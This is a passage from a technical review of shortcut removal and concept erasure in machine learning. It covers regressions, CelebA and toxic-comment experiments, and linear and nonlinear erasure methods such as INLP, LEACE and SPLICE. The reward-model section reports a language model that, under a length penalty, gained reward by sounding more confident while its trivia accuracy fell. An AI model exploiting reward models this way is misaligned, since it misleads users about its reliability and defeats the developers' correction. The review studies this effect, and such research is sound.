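Noisy or incomplete core features explain the accuracy losses on the coloured digits and probably many of those on the tabular data. "What concept erasure removes along with the concept" covers damage to core features inside a language model. The change in the solution that training reaches is the least intuitive of the three, and a very small example can produce it.

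### A regression with one training example

Suppose the right answer y depends on two features, z₁ and z₂, and the shortcut s depends on the same two:

y = 2z₁ + 2z₂

s = z₁ + αz₂

where α is a fixed number. The shortcut is redundant, since anyone who knows z₁ and z₂ can calculate it. Deleting it also leaves z₁ and z₂ intact, so the two familiar reasons for a drop don't apply.

The training data consist of a single example with z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, which gives y = 2 and s = 1. Many sets of weights fit this example perfectly. Khani and Liang assume that training finds the set with the smallest sum of squared weights, as gradient descent does in linear regression if all weights start at zero.

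Without the shortcut, the solution puts a weight of 2 on z₁ and 0 on z₂, and the squares add up to 4. With the shortcut, the model can share the work between z₁ and s by giving each a weight of 1, which brings the sum down to 2. Its prediction is then

z₁ + s = z₁ + (z₁ + αz₂) = 2z₁ + αz₂

So the model with the shortcut implicitly gives z₂ a weight of α, although z₂ was zero in the only example it trained on. The true weight is 2, and the model without the shortcut uses 0. Removing the shortcut therefore increases the error whenever α is less than 2 away from 2, which means between 0 and 4. For a test input with z₁ = z₂ = 1, the right answer is 4, and the predictions are:

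| α | With the shortcut | Without it | Effect of removal on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 2 | falls from 3 to 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | rises from 1 to 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | rises from 0 to 2 |
| 5 | 7 | 2 | falls from 3 to 2 |

Something similar could happen in a toxicity classifier whose inputs are the words in a comment and the number of them on a blocklist. The count is redundant because the words determine it. If the training comments contain only some of the listed insults, a classifier that uses the count will also react to the others, while one without it will not. But if the list also includes "gay", the count will make the classifier react to that word too.

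### When removal hurts

Removing a shortcut can help one group and hurt another. Khani and Liang add a third feature, so that y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃ and s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃, and again train on one example in which only z₁ is non-zero. The model with the shortcut implicitly gives z₂ a weight of 2, which is correct, and z₃ a weight of −2, which is worse than ignoring z₃. Removing the shortcut therefore increases the error for people who differ mainly in z₂ and reduces it for people who differ mainly in z₃.

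Their general condition concerns directions in which the training examples don't vary. Both models fit the training data perfectly, so all their errors come from these unseen directions. Training gives the shortcut a weight that depends on how well it tracks the answer in the directions the data cover. Removing the shortcut increases the error if this weight has the same sign as the best weight for the unseen directions and is less than twice as large. In the one-example regression, the trained weight is 1 and the best weight is 2/α, so the condition again holds for α between 0 and 4.

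A developer can't check this condition from the labelled training data, which contain no information about how the answer varies in the unseen directions. Khani and Liang prove that even when different features determine the shortcut and the answer, removing the shortcut can raise or lower accuracy, depending on the training and test data.

Balancing the data doesn't guarantee a gain from removal either. Dixon and colleagues tried to fix the Wikipedia classifier by adding comments until each identity term was about equally common in toxic and non-toxic ones. The shortcut then no longer predicts the label by itself, so removing it looks harmless. Khani and Liang show that the effect still depends on the other features. In one of their examples,

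y = z₁ + z₃

s = z₁ + z₂ − z₃ − z₄

and the two training inputs are (1, 0, 0, 0), with y = 1, and (0, 1, 0, 0), with y = 0. The shortcut equals 1 in both, so it reveals nothing about the answer. Training nevertheless gives it a weight of 1/3, since this reduces the sum of squared weights from 1 to 2/3. The first two test inputs below come from the paper, and the other two follow the same rules. The shortcut equals 1 in all four.

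| Test input | Right answer | With the shortcut | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2, 1, 0) | 1 | −1/3 | 0 |
| (0, 2, 0, 1) | 0 | −1/3 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, −2) | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| (−1, 1, 1, −2) | 0 | −2/3 | −1 |

Removing the shortcut moves both predictions closer to the right answer in the first pair and further from it in the second. This happens even though the relation between shortcut and answer is the same in both pairs and in the training data.

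### Earrings, lipstick and toxic comments

Khani and Liang then tested small non-linear networks on real photographs. The task was to predict whether a celebrity in the CelebA collection was wearing lipstick. The network had two layers with 128 hidden units, and it trained on 1,000 labelled photographs. As the shortcut, they gave it an extra input stating whether the person wore earrings. People with earrings were almost five times as likely to wear lipstick as not to. These are the average accuracies over 50 runs:

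| Group | Share of photographs | With the earrings input | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Only lipstick | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Only earrings | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Overall accuracy fell by one point, but it changed much more within some groups. It rose by 25.8 points for people with only earrings and fell by 10.9 points for people with both. Weighted by group size, the gains add 2.5 points to overall accuracy and the losses subtract 3.5.

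If an attacker set the earrings input to whichever value was worse for each photograph, the model with that input would drop to 66.7% accuracy, below the 82.5% of the model without it. Khani and Liang prove that, in the linear case, the model with the shortcut always does worse under such an attack.

Any earrings visible in the photograph were still there after removal, so the network lost little or no information that it couldn't in principle have found elsewhere. The change in what training finds is therefore a plausible cause of the loss, though a small network may also have been unable to extract the information from the pixels. An artificial task with pairs of handwritten digits gives more direct support. The difference between the two models on that task shrank as the number of training examples grew, which is what we would expect if unseen directions caused it. "How to specify and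 measure collateral loss" uses the figures from this task for a break-even calculation.

Larger models can also benefit from removing a shortcut. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), very large models had a worst-group error of about 55% on artificial data, compared with 28.5% for the best small model. The large models relied on the shortcut and memorised the training examples that contradicted it. When the researchers replaced the shortcut with noise, a large model had the lowest worst-group error.

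To classify toxic comments, Khani and Liang trained a logistic regression on word frequencies from 500 labelled comments. When they replaced 17 identity terms, including "gay", with a placeholder, overall accuracy fell from 90.1% to 89.0%. Accuracy changed most on comments containing "gay", falling by 40 points on toxic ones and rising by 19 points on harmless ones. By the L/(L + G) formula, the replacement raises accuracy on comments containing "gay" only if more than about 68% of them are harmless. That is likely on a support forum, but the share was about 42% in Dixon and colleagues' data.

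Removal made the classifier treat the groups more equally. Before removal, the share of toxic comments it recognised differed by up to 70.1 percentage points between identity terms, compared with 28.4 points afterwards. For harmless comments, the largest difference fell from 20.5 to 1.8 points. A developer who cares most about equal treatment might accept the lower accuracy.

### Self-training on unlabelled data

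If the accuracy loss comes from unseen directions, unlabelled examples that vary in those directions should help. Khani and Liang's remedy is robust self-training. The developer first trains a model with the shortcut on the labelled data and uses it to label a large set of unlabelled examples, then trains a second model, without the shortcut, on both sets.

In the one-example regression, an unlabelled example with z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 1 has a shortcut value of α, so the first model labels it α. The second model then learns the weights 2 and α for z₁ and z₂. It makes the same predictions as the first model, but changing s no longer affects them. It also repeats the first model's mistakes, so if α is −1, the developer would have done better without self-training.

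In the experiments, self-training restored all of the lost accuracy on the digit pairs and most of it on CelebA, where the second model reached 83.2%. It also kept most of the improvement for people with only earrings, with 58.7% accuracy on that group. The theory had instead predicted that the second model would inherit the first model's low accuracy on this group.

Self-training worked less well on toxic comments, where accuracy rose only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Among the errors, Khani and Liang found comments that would be toxic about some groups but not others, so the identity term was part of the evidence. They also found questionable labels, such as a toxic label on a comment stating that a username "is gay". A model without the identity term can't reproduce such labels, however much unlabelled data self-training adds, so at least part of the loss here comes from incomplete core features.

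### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

Removing one shortcut can increase a model's reliance on the others. Khani and Liang show this with a single training example in which two shortcuts and a third input, z₁, all equal 1 and the correct output is 2. When all three inputs are available, each gets a weight of 2/3. When one shortcut is removed, the other two inputs have to produce the same total, so their weights rise to 1 and the model becomes 50% more sensitive to the remaining shortcut.

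A similar, smaller effect appeared on CelebA. In a network with both hair colour and earrings as extra inputs, removing hair colour lowered accuracy on people with only earrings from 37.0% to 33.3%. An attacker who changed the earrings input could then lower accuracy by 16.8 points, up from 15.4.

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) reports the same problem in larger image models. Many ImageNet photographs of cartons carry a watermark, which models had learned to associate with cartons. Adding a watermark to every test image raised accuracy on cartons by 40 points for a standard network and by 52 points for a network trained on images with altered textures to discourage it from relying on texture. However, the watermark lowered overall accuracy less for the second network than for the standard one, so which network relied on it more depends on the measure used.

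Removing a shortcut can also lower a group's accuracy when no other shortcut gains weight. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses a linear model that adds up the evidence from core features and shortcuts. Suppose a harmless comment mentions the word "gay", which counts 4 points towards "toxic". The rest of its content counts 3 points towards "harmless", and its lack of capital letters counts another 2, so the classifier gets it right by one point. If the developer removes the capital-letter shortcut, the classifier gets it wrong by one point, because that shortcut had been partly offsetting the word "gay". Alavi calls this a loss of accidental support.

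In this model, removing a shortcut can turn an individual group from right to wrong, but it never lowers the worst-group accuracy. The developer also does not have to remove every shortcut. If the identity term is removed first, the 3 points of core evidence outweigh the 2 points at most from capital letters, so the answer is correct whenever the core evidence points the right way. This argues for removing the strongest shortcut first. In simulations, 98.4% of the predicted group losses occurred when the shortcut was randomised in every training example, but only 35% occurred when it was randomised in half of them.

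Alavi's analysis also covers edits that accidentally change an example's correct label. For instance, a developer might have another model rewrite comments to vary the identity term and keep the original labels, but some rewrites could change whether the comment is abusive. When the training data had no other noise, one such error among 1,000 examples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero. Regularisation, which penalises large weights, made the model less sensitive to these errors.

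### Evidence from language models

Khani and Liang's models were tiny by current standards, and they trained each one from scratch. Fine-tuning a language model also leaves many directions unseen, because the model has far more parameters than there are examples. But fine-tuning starts from weights pretrained on a great deal of text, so the effect may well be weaker. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes it as unclear how best to mitigate shortcuts in models that are pretrained and then fine-tuned.

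Reinforcement learning provides the clearest recent evidence of one shortcut replacing another. Developers often train language models to maximise the score of a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people prefer. Reward models tend to favour long answers, so developers commonly subtract a penalty for length. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B with no penalty, a moderate penalty or a strong penalty, and repeated each run four times.

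| Measure | No penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of answers, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Probability that a correct answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the decline. Lamparth and colleagues argue that penalising length discourages hedging, and that reward models favour answers that sound confident, so the model gained reward through confidence instead of length.

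The rise in confidence is small compared with the 15-point fall in accuracy, so substitution may not explain the whole fall. Longer answers may have helped the model work out what it knew, in which case the penalty removed something useful. Lamparth and colleagues also set the size of the penalty by hand instead of matching it to the reward model's preference for length, so it may have overcorrected.

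They also prove that no score based on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a substitution, because the difference appears only in what the model writes after training. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported enough to rule out substitution. That proof weakens an encouraging result from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), which trained reward models against length, jargon and vagueness together. All three preferences moved closer to those of human raters, while scores on RewardBench, a standard test, fell by about 0.9%. Correcting all three at once evidently prevented them from replacing one another, but RewardBench uses a fixed set of answers, so it can't show whether a language model trained on these rewards would exploit something else.

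Two studies of social bias found side effects that are harder to interpret. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to avoid gender bias, using questions about people in short stories. Accuracy rose on average for every kind of bias they tested. But all three models became significantly worse on questions about physical appearance when the story didn't contain the answer and the model should have said so. Naming anyone counts as a wrong answer to such a question, so the accuracy figures don't show whether the models relied more on stereotypes about appearance or guessed more often.

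Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, applied four bias mitigation methods to ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, targeting one kind of bias at a time. They used a score that combines coherence with lack of bias. It improved significantly for the targeted bias in 20.6% of cases and worsened significantly for other biases in 31.5% of evaluations. Some of these declines may be due to less coherent text rather than more bias.

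Three of those four methods change the model's activations or its prompt without retraining, so the models could not learn a new solution. In the one-example regression, the trained model has a weight of 1 on both z₁ and the shortcut. If a developer sets the shortcut to zero after training, the prediction for the training example drops from 2 to 1, although the right answer is still 2. A model trained without the shortcut would have given z₁ a weight of 2 and got this example right.

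## What concept erasure removes along with the concept

Features inside a language model share the same activations, unlike the columns of a table, so removing one can damage others. In the first section, for example, the projection shortened a slanted hostility direction. Premise 4 is that a developer can remove the intended feature without damaging others.

Newer erasure methods do much less accidental damage than older ones. But when the concept is correlated with the right answer, any method will cause some loss.

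### Linear guardedness

Most erasure methods aim for linear guardedness, meaning that no linear classifier predicts the concept better than a constant guess. In the general definition from *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022), a representation is guarded against a family of classifiers if every classifier in the family extracts less than some small amount ε of information about the concept.

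For linear classifiers there is a simpler test. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove that under the usual (convex) training losses, a representation x linearly guards a concept z exactly when

Cov(x, z) = 0

The covariance of an activation with the concept is positive if the two tend to rise together and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls. Cov(x, z) is the vector of these covariances for all the activations. For a yes-or-no concept, it points along the difference in means described in the first section, so zero covariance means that texts with and without the concept have the same average representation.

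The proof uses the fact that a linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score at the group's average point. With a convex loss, the spread of a group around its average can only increase the loss. If all the groups have the same average point, the classifier can therefore do no better than giving every text the same score.

Suppose an eraser multiplies each representation by a matrix P. The covariance becomes P·Cov(x, z), so the eraser works exactly when P maps the vector Cov(x, z) to zero. This condition determines which direction P must remove, but not what P does to other directions.

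### Iterative nullspace projection

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the method used in the word-overlap experiment described earlier. INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, removes the classifier's direction from the model's representations, and repeats both steps until no new linear classifier beats guessing.

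Each classifier minimises its own prediction error, and each projection moves the points only as far as needed to remove its direction, but the procedure does not minimise the total damage over all the rounds.

INLP was first tested on word embeddings, an older kind of representation that gives each word one fixed vector. A linear classifier could tell the most male-associated words from the most female-associated ones with 100% accuracy, which fell to 49.3% after 35 rounds of INLP. Removing directions learned from data worked much better than removing hand-picked ones. Ten rounds of INLP lowered accuracy to 54.4%, whereas removing ten hand-picked directions, such as the difference between "he" and "she", lowered it only to 80.7%.

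The cost to other tasks was higher when the concept was correlated with the task. In one experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues classified tweets as happy or sad and erased whether a tweet was in African American or Standard American English. They varied the share of happy tweets in African American English, and gave the sad tweets the opposite proportions. The gap in this table is the difference between the two dialects in how often the classifier recognised a sentiment correctly:

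| Share of happy tweets in African American English | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% | 75% | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 60% | 78% | 74% | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 70% | 81% | 66% | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 84% | 67% | 0.45 | 0.15 |

Before erasure, accuracy rose from 76% to 84% as dialect became more predictive of sentiment. If INLP had removed only dialect, accuracy should have returned to about 76%. It fell to 67%, so INLP probably removed information about sentiment too. However, a network trained on unbalanced tweets may also have learned less about sentiment.

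### Probes that learn the wrong direction

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, trace the loss of task features during concept erasure to the probe. A probe learns whatever separates the groups defined by the concept well, which can include features that belong to the task. They prove that this can happen even when the concept's own features would classify every example correctly.

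The proof concerns probes that maximise the margin, the distance between the boundary and the nearest example. Suppose a representation has one coordinate for gender and one for profession, and there are four biographies:

| Biography | Original point (gender, profession) | Point after one round of INLP |
|---|---|---|
| Male doctor | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Male nurse | (3, −1) | (2, −2) |
| Female nurse | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
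| Female doctor | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) |

The gender coordinate alone separates men from women with a margin of 1. The diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) separates them with a margin of 1.41, so the probe learns that direction and INLP projects it out. Suppose a profession classifier uses only the second coordinate and labels positive values as doctors. Before the projection, it gives both doctors a score of 1. Afterward, it gives the female doctor 2 and the male doctor 0, so its scores now depend on gender when they didn't before. A second round would remove the other diagonal and move all four biographies to (0, 0).

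Kumar and colleagues looked for the same effects in RoBERTa. They trained classifiers only on examples with a single value of the concept, so that the classifiers would not use it. A good erasure method should not affect such a classifier. On MultiNLI, where the concept was the presence of negation words, INLP eventually reduced the classifier to guessing whenever concept and label were correlated at all in the data given to INLP. On two collections of tweets, accuracy ended below 60%.

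Stopping erasure early is not a safe remedy. In an artificial task at one level of correlation, changing the concept in the text shifted the predicted probability by about 25% by the time accuracy first dropped, which was more than before erasure.

Adversarial removal trains a model so that a probe can't detect the concept. On MultiNLI, this reduced the model's reliance on negation words but didn't eliminate it, and on the other three datasets it didn't reduce reliance on the concept significantly. It even caused a classifier that hadn't used the concept to start using it.

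A drop in accuracy after INLP is therefore weak evidence that a model was using the concept, which is another reason to be cautious about the word-overlap experiment.

Kumar and colleagues recommend checking that an eraser leaves a clean classifier clean. They also propose a spuriousness score:

ψ = |1 − A/A*|

where A is the classifier's accuracy on examples that break the usual correlation, and A* is the accuracy of a clean classifier on the same examples. If A is 60% and A* is 80%, the score is 0.25.

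### LEACE

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, doesn't train a probe. Belrose and colleagues calculate the eraser directly from the covariances, by solving

minimise E‖Px − x‖² over P, provided that P·Cov(x, z) = 0

where E‖Px − x‖² is the average squared distance that the points move. The solution has three steps. LEACE first whitens the data, which means transforming it so that all coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1. It then projects out the directions that covary with the concept, at right angles, and finally reverses the whitening. For a yes-or-no concept it removes a single direction.

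An example from the paper shows what whitening achieves. Let the first coordinate x₁ and the concept z be independent coin flips with values −1 and +1, and let the second coordinate be x₂ = x₁ + z. Only the second coordinate covaries with the concept. An ordinary projection sets it to zero, which moves the points by an average squared distance of 2. LEACE replaces it with x₁, which moves them by an average squared distance of 1. Both methods erase the concept completely, but LEACE keeps the part of x₂ that is unrelated to the concept.

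Spectral attribute removal (SAL) would use the ordinary projection in this example. As *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) describes, SAL projects out the directions with the highest covariance with the concept, without whitening. For yes-or-no concepts, it is equivalent to Mean Projection, which removes the difference in means. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) found that this single projection hid gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours.

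In the LEACE paper, Belrose and colleagues mainly criticize INLP for deleting too much. They erased parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from single layers of BERT. LEACE removed 17 dimensions to erase 18 categories. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by guessing the most common one. The two methods also led to different conclusions about the model, because erasure did the most harm at layer 11 with LEACE and at layer 6 with INLP. The INLP result is hard to attribute to parts of speech because INLP removed hundreds of dimensions.

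They then erased parts of speech from every layer of larger models and measured how well the models predicted text, in bits per byte (lower is better):

| Model | No erasure | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Using only word frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |

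Some of the increase in prediction error under LEACE is intended, because a model that can't tell nouns from verbs should predict text less well. Both methods erase the same concept, so the further increase under SAL comes from removing other information. A researcher who used only SAL would have overestimated how much the models relied on parts of speech.

LEACE's projections can lengthen some representations, and over many layers this sometimes made the activations grow without limit. Belrose and colleagues solved the problem by blending in some of the SAL projection where necessary.

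LEACE also cannot separate a concept from a task when the two are correlated. In the table of four biographies, men average (2, 0) and women (−2, 0), so the difference in means lies along the gender coordinate. But if there were two male doctors for each male nurse, and two female nurses for each female doctor, the averages would be (1.67, 0.33) and (−1.67, −0.33). The difference would then include some information about profession, which an eraser would have to remove in order to erase gender.

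### SPLICE and a two-dimensional example

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, tried to protect the task explicitly. Their method, SPLICE, adds a second condition to the LEACE problem. With y as the right answer for the task, it solves

minimise E‖Px − x‖² over P, provided that P·Cov(x, z) = 0 and P·Cov(x, y) = Cov(x, y)

SPLICE also whitens the data, projects out the concept and reverses the whitening, but it uses an oblique projection that preserves the covariance between the representation and the task. This is impossible if the concept and the task covary with the representation in the same direction.

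Suppose a representation has two uncorrelated coordinates, x₁ and x₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1, so that whitening changes nothing. The concept is z = x₁, and the right answer is y = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂. The concept covariance is then (1, 0), and the task covariance is (0.6, 0.8). LEACE sets the first coordinate to zero. SPLICE replaces it with 0.75x₂, which restores the coordinate's task covariance because 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6.

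| | Original | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | (x₁, x₂) | (0, x₂) | (0.75x₂, x₂) |
| Covariance with the task | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Prediction with refitted weights | 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ | 0.8x₂ | 0.8x₂ |
| Mean squared error, refitted | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Prediction with the old weights | 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ | 0.8x₂ | 1.25x₂ |
| Mean squared error, old weights | 0 | 0.36 | 0.56 |

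A refitted linear predictor keeps 64% of the explained variance either way. The other 36% came from x₁, and no linear eraser of the concept can preserve it.

If the weights stay frozen at 0.6 and 0.8, the methods give different predictions. SPLICE preserves the prediction's covariance with the right answer, as intended, but it does so by making the prediction too sensitive to x₂, including any noise x₂ would contain in a real representation. The squared error is therefore higher than under LEACE. This holds in general for a frozen predictor fitted by least squares, because LEACE gives such a predictor the lowest squared error possible with any linear eraser of the concept.

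The overreaction grows quickly with the correlation r between the concept and the right answer. With the old weights, the squared error in this example is r² after LEACE and r²/(1 − r²) after SPLICE. At r = 0.9 these are 0.81 and 4.26, whereas always predicting the average would give an error of 1. However, a classifier that uses only the prediction's sign would give the same answers after either method, since 0.8x₂ and 1.25x₂ always have the same sign.

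### When only the erased subspace matters

The errors are equal after refitting because of a theorem by Holstege and colleagues. If two projections remove the same subspace, refitting a linear model without regularisation after either one gives exactly the same predictions. This holds when the loss has a unique minimum, as it usually does in linear and logistic regression.

This is because an invertible linear map connects the two sets of edited representations. Refitting can undo any effect of a linear edit except the loss of information. In the example, the extra coordinate SPLICE creates is a rescaled copy of x₂, so it adds no information, and a refitted model can adjust its weights to compensate.

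The same reasoning shows that some edits only appear to erase a concept. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) examines a soft filter that shrinks concept directions without deleting them. A newly fitted linear probe predicted the concepts with a balanced accuracy of 0.893 both before and after the filter.

The equivalence does not hold under regularisation. To predict 0.8x₂ after LEACE, a model needs a weight of 0.8, whose square is 0.64. After SPLICE, it can use weights of 0.384 and 0.512, whose squares sum to about 0.41. A penalty on squared weights therefore suppresses the task signal less after SPLICE.

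Holstege and colleagues tested this on biographies, where the task was to predict whether someone was a professor and the concept to erase was gender. When 90% of the professors in the training data were men and 90% of the others were women, LEACE kept only 7% of the squared size of the task covariance and SAL kept 0.1%. When they refitted with regularisation, SPLICE had higher overall and worst-group accuracy than the other two on test data where gender and profession were uncorrelated. These differences disappeared as they weakened the regularisation.

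They also disappeared in a more realistic test with all 28 professions, where gender and profession are less strongly related. With the last layer frozen, accuracy was 81.3% without erasure, 81.1% after LEACE or SPLICE, and 78.4% after SAL. With refitting, accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of the original for all three methods.

Refitting can also bring back the bias that the developer wanted to remove. In an experiment on the same biographies, Belrose and colleagues found that LEACE lowered profession accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3% and reduced a measure of the gap between men and women from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier raised accuracy to 78.1% but also raised the gap to 0.158. This is probably because guardedness holds for the dataset as a whole, but, as Ravfogel and colleagues point out, a classifier may still be able to predict gender among the nurses alone.

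### Stereotype and fact in Llama

What an eraser does to the rest of the representation matters more in large language models, because developers can rarely retrain the last layer. Holstege and colleagues tried to remove gender stereotypes from Llama models, such as the association of "plumber" with men, while preserving factual gender, such as the fact that "waitress" means a woman by definition.

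They used 320 words for professions, each with a stereotype score and a factual score, in prompts such as "The plumber wanted that". For each prompt they measured the odds that the next word was "he" and not "she", and used regression to separate the influence of the two scores. They selected the test prompts so that the scores were uncorrelated. In the table, each number is the factor by which the odds of "he" change when a score rises by one unit, so 1 means no influence:

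| Model | Score | Original | SAL | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Stereotype | 3.59 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Llama 2 7B | Factual | 15.71 | 5.90 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | Stereotype | 3.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Llama 2 13B | Factual | 20.2 | 4.81 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | Stereotype | 3.98 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B | Factual | 19.02 | 3.50 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

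All three methods removed most of the stereotype's influence, but their side effects on the factual factor differed greatly. In Llama 2 7B, SAL cut it by more than half, LEACE cut it by about a quarter, and SPLICE raised it by about half.

It is doubtful that an increase counts as preservation. SPLICE preserves a covariance in the representation, and the two-dimensional example shows that this can make a frozen model respond more strongly than before. The effect was larger when Holstege and colleagues edited the last nine layers of Llama 2 7B. SPLICE raised the factual factor from 15.71 to 78.17, and even LEACE raised it to 26.12. A developer who only wants the model to use "she" after "waitress" may welcome this. But if the goal is to change only the stereotype, 78.17 is further from the original 15.71 than 12.14 is. In Llama 3 8B, SPLICE did not fully preserve the factual factor either,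 although it did better than the other methods.

The stereotype factors also fell below 1, so a more male stereotype now made "he" slightly less likely. The example suggests why. The original prediction depended only on y, but after LEACE the prediction with the old weights is 0.8x₂, which equals y − 0.6z, so for a given right answer it falls as the concept rises. An eraser makes the output uncorrelated with the stereotype across the training professions. If stereotypes usually agree with the facts there, the output must favor "he" less as the stereotype becomes more male, once the facts are held fixed. After SPLICE the prediction is 1.56y − 0.94z, which falls faster as z rises, and in all three Llama models the stereotype factor was lower with SPLICE than with LEACE.

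A second test used sentences with two professions and a pronoun, such as one in which a mechanic gives a clerk a present "because he won the lottery". The model had to name the profession the pronoun referred to. SPLICE improved accuracy more than the other methods in two of the three models, especially where the right answer went against the stereotype. But its performance in Llama 2 7B declined as the researchers edited more layers, perhaps because it had to preserve covariances with 40 professions at once.

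Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of when preserving the task covariance is best. They also warn that SPLICE can distort the representation, because it prioritizes preserving this covariance over keeping edits small, and that it sometimes fails in middle layers.

### Nonlinear erasure

A nonlinear classifier can still recover a concept that is linearly guarded. Suppose one activation is 0 for every text about a man, and is −1 or +1 equally often for texts about women. The average is 0 for both groups, so the activation is linearly guarded, but checking whether it is zero reveals the gender every time. After INLP had reduced a linear classifier to chance accuracy on the word embeddings, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a small neural network that still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. The later layers of a language model are also nonlinear, so they might be able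 to use the remaining gender information.

The problem persists in newer models. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) erased sycophancy, gender and safety labels from 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. After linear erasure with LEACE, a nonlinear probe's accuracy still differed by an average of about 19 percentage points from the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. Linear erasure was enough for sycophancy. Gender was the hardest to remove without damage because it is strongly correlated with profession, which they wanted to keep.

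In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) learn a projection that matches the whole distribution of representations between groups, not just the average. The developer chooses how many dimensions to keep, and keeping fewer removes more of the concept but also more of everything else. Saillenfest and Lemberger consider nonlinear erasure largely an open problem. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) traces this trade-off during erasure and finds it milder in more capable models, whose representations separate concepts better.

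Avitan and colleagues repeatedly train a nonlinear probe for the concept and edit each representation to make the concept harder for the probe to detect. They restrict the edits to directions in which similar, unedited representations vary. Their best version reduced the probe's accuracy to near chance in most cases, even with limits on the damage to other information (see "How to specify and measure collateral loss"). Without the restriction on directions, the edits removed less of the concept and did more damage.

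Avitan and colleagues accept that a failed probe does not prove the information is gone, because a different probe might succeed. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless the developer knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a representation could hold the concept in encrypted form. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) offers a guarantee if the new representation is independent of the concept and a decoder can reconstruct the original representation from the new one and the concept together.

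*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) describes the aim as removing all information about the concept while keeping as much as possible of the original representation. Even for a perfect eraser, these goals conflict whenever the concept is correlated with something useful. Suppose half the biographies are of doctors and half of nurses, and that 80% of the doctors and 20% of the nurses are men. If a representation contains no information about gender, a classifier that uses it must predict "doctor" for the same share of men as of women. But 80% of the men are doctors and only 20% of the women are, so its error rates for the two groups add up to at least 60%. Since the groups are the same size, its accuracy can't exceed 70%, even if a classifier using the original representation could identify every profession correctly.

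A developer can avoid this loss by requiring only that gender be unpredictable among people with the same profession. The representation could then keep all the information about profession, although anyone could still guess gender from profession alone with 80% accuracy. Ravfogel and colleagues used a version of this approach in their classification experiments, training each probe on examples from a single class. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) likewise fits a separate probe for each correct answer to measure how much of the concept remains.

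Removing a representation's overall correlation with a concept can conflict with removing the correlation among cases with the same right answer. In the two-dimensional example, LEACE leaves only the coordinate x₂, which is uncorrelated with the concept overall. But x₂ = (y − 0.6z)/0.8, where y is the right answer and z is the concept, so x₂ determines the concept exactly among cases with the same right answer.

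## Side effects of steering and feature ablation in language models

Most tests of concept erasure use classifiers, which give each text a single label. An edit to a generative model affects every sentence the model writes while the edit is active, so it can go wrong in many more ways. Premise 4 is that the edit changes the intended feature and nothing else.

In tests on small open models, well-chosen edits usually left general knowledge and reasoning almost intact, but they often changed behaviours more closely related to the target. Some of this damage came from poorly targeted edits, and more precise edits avoided it. In other cases, accuracy fell because the removed feature had been useful, and better targeting alone would probably not have helped.

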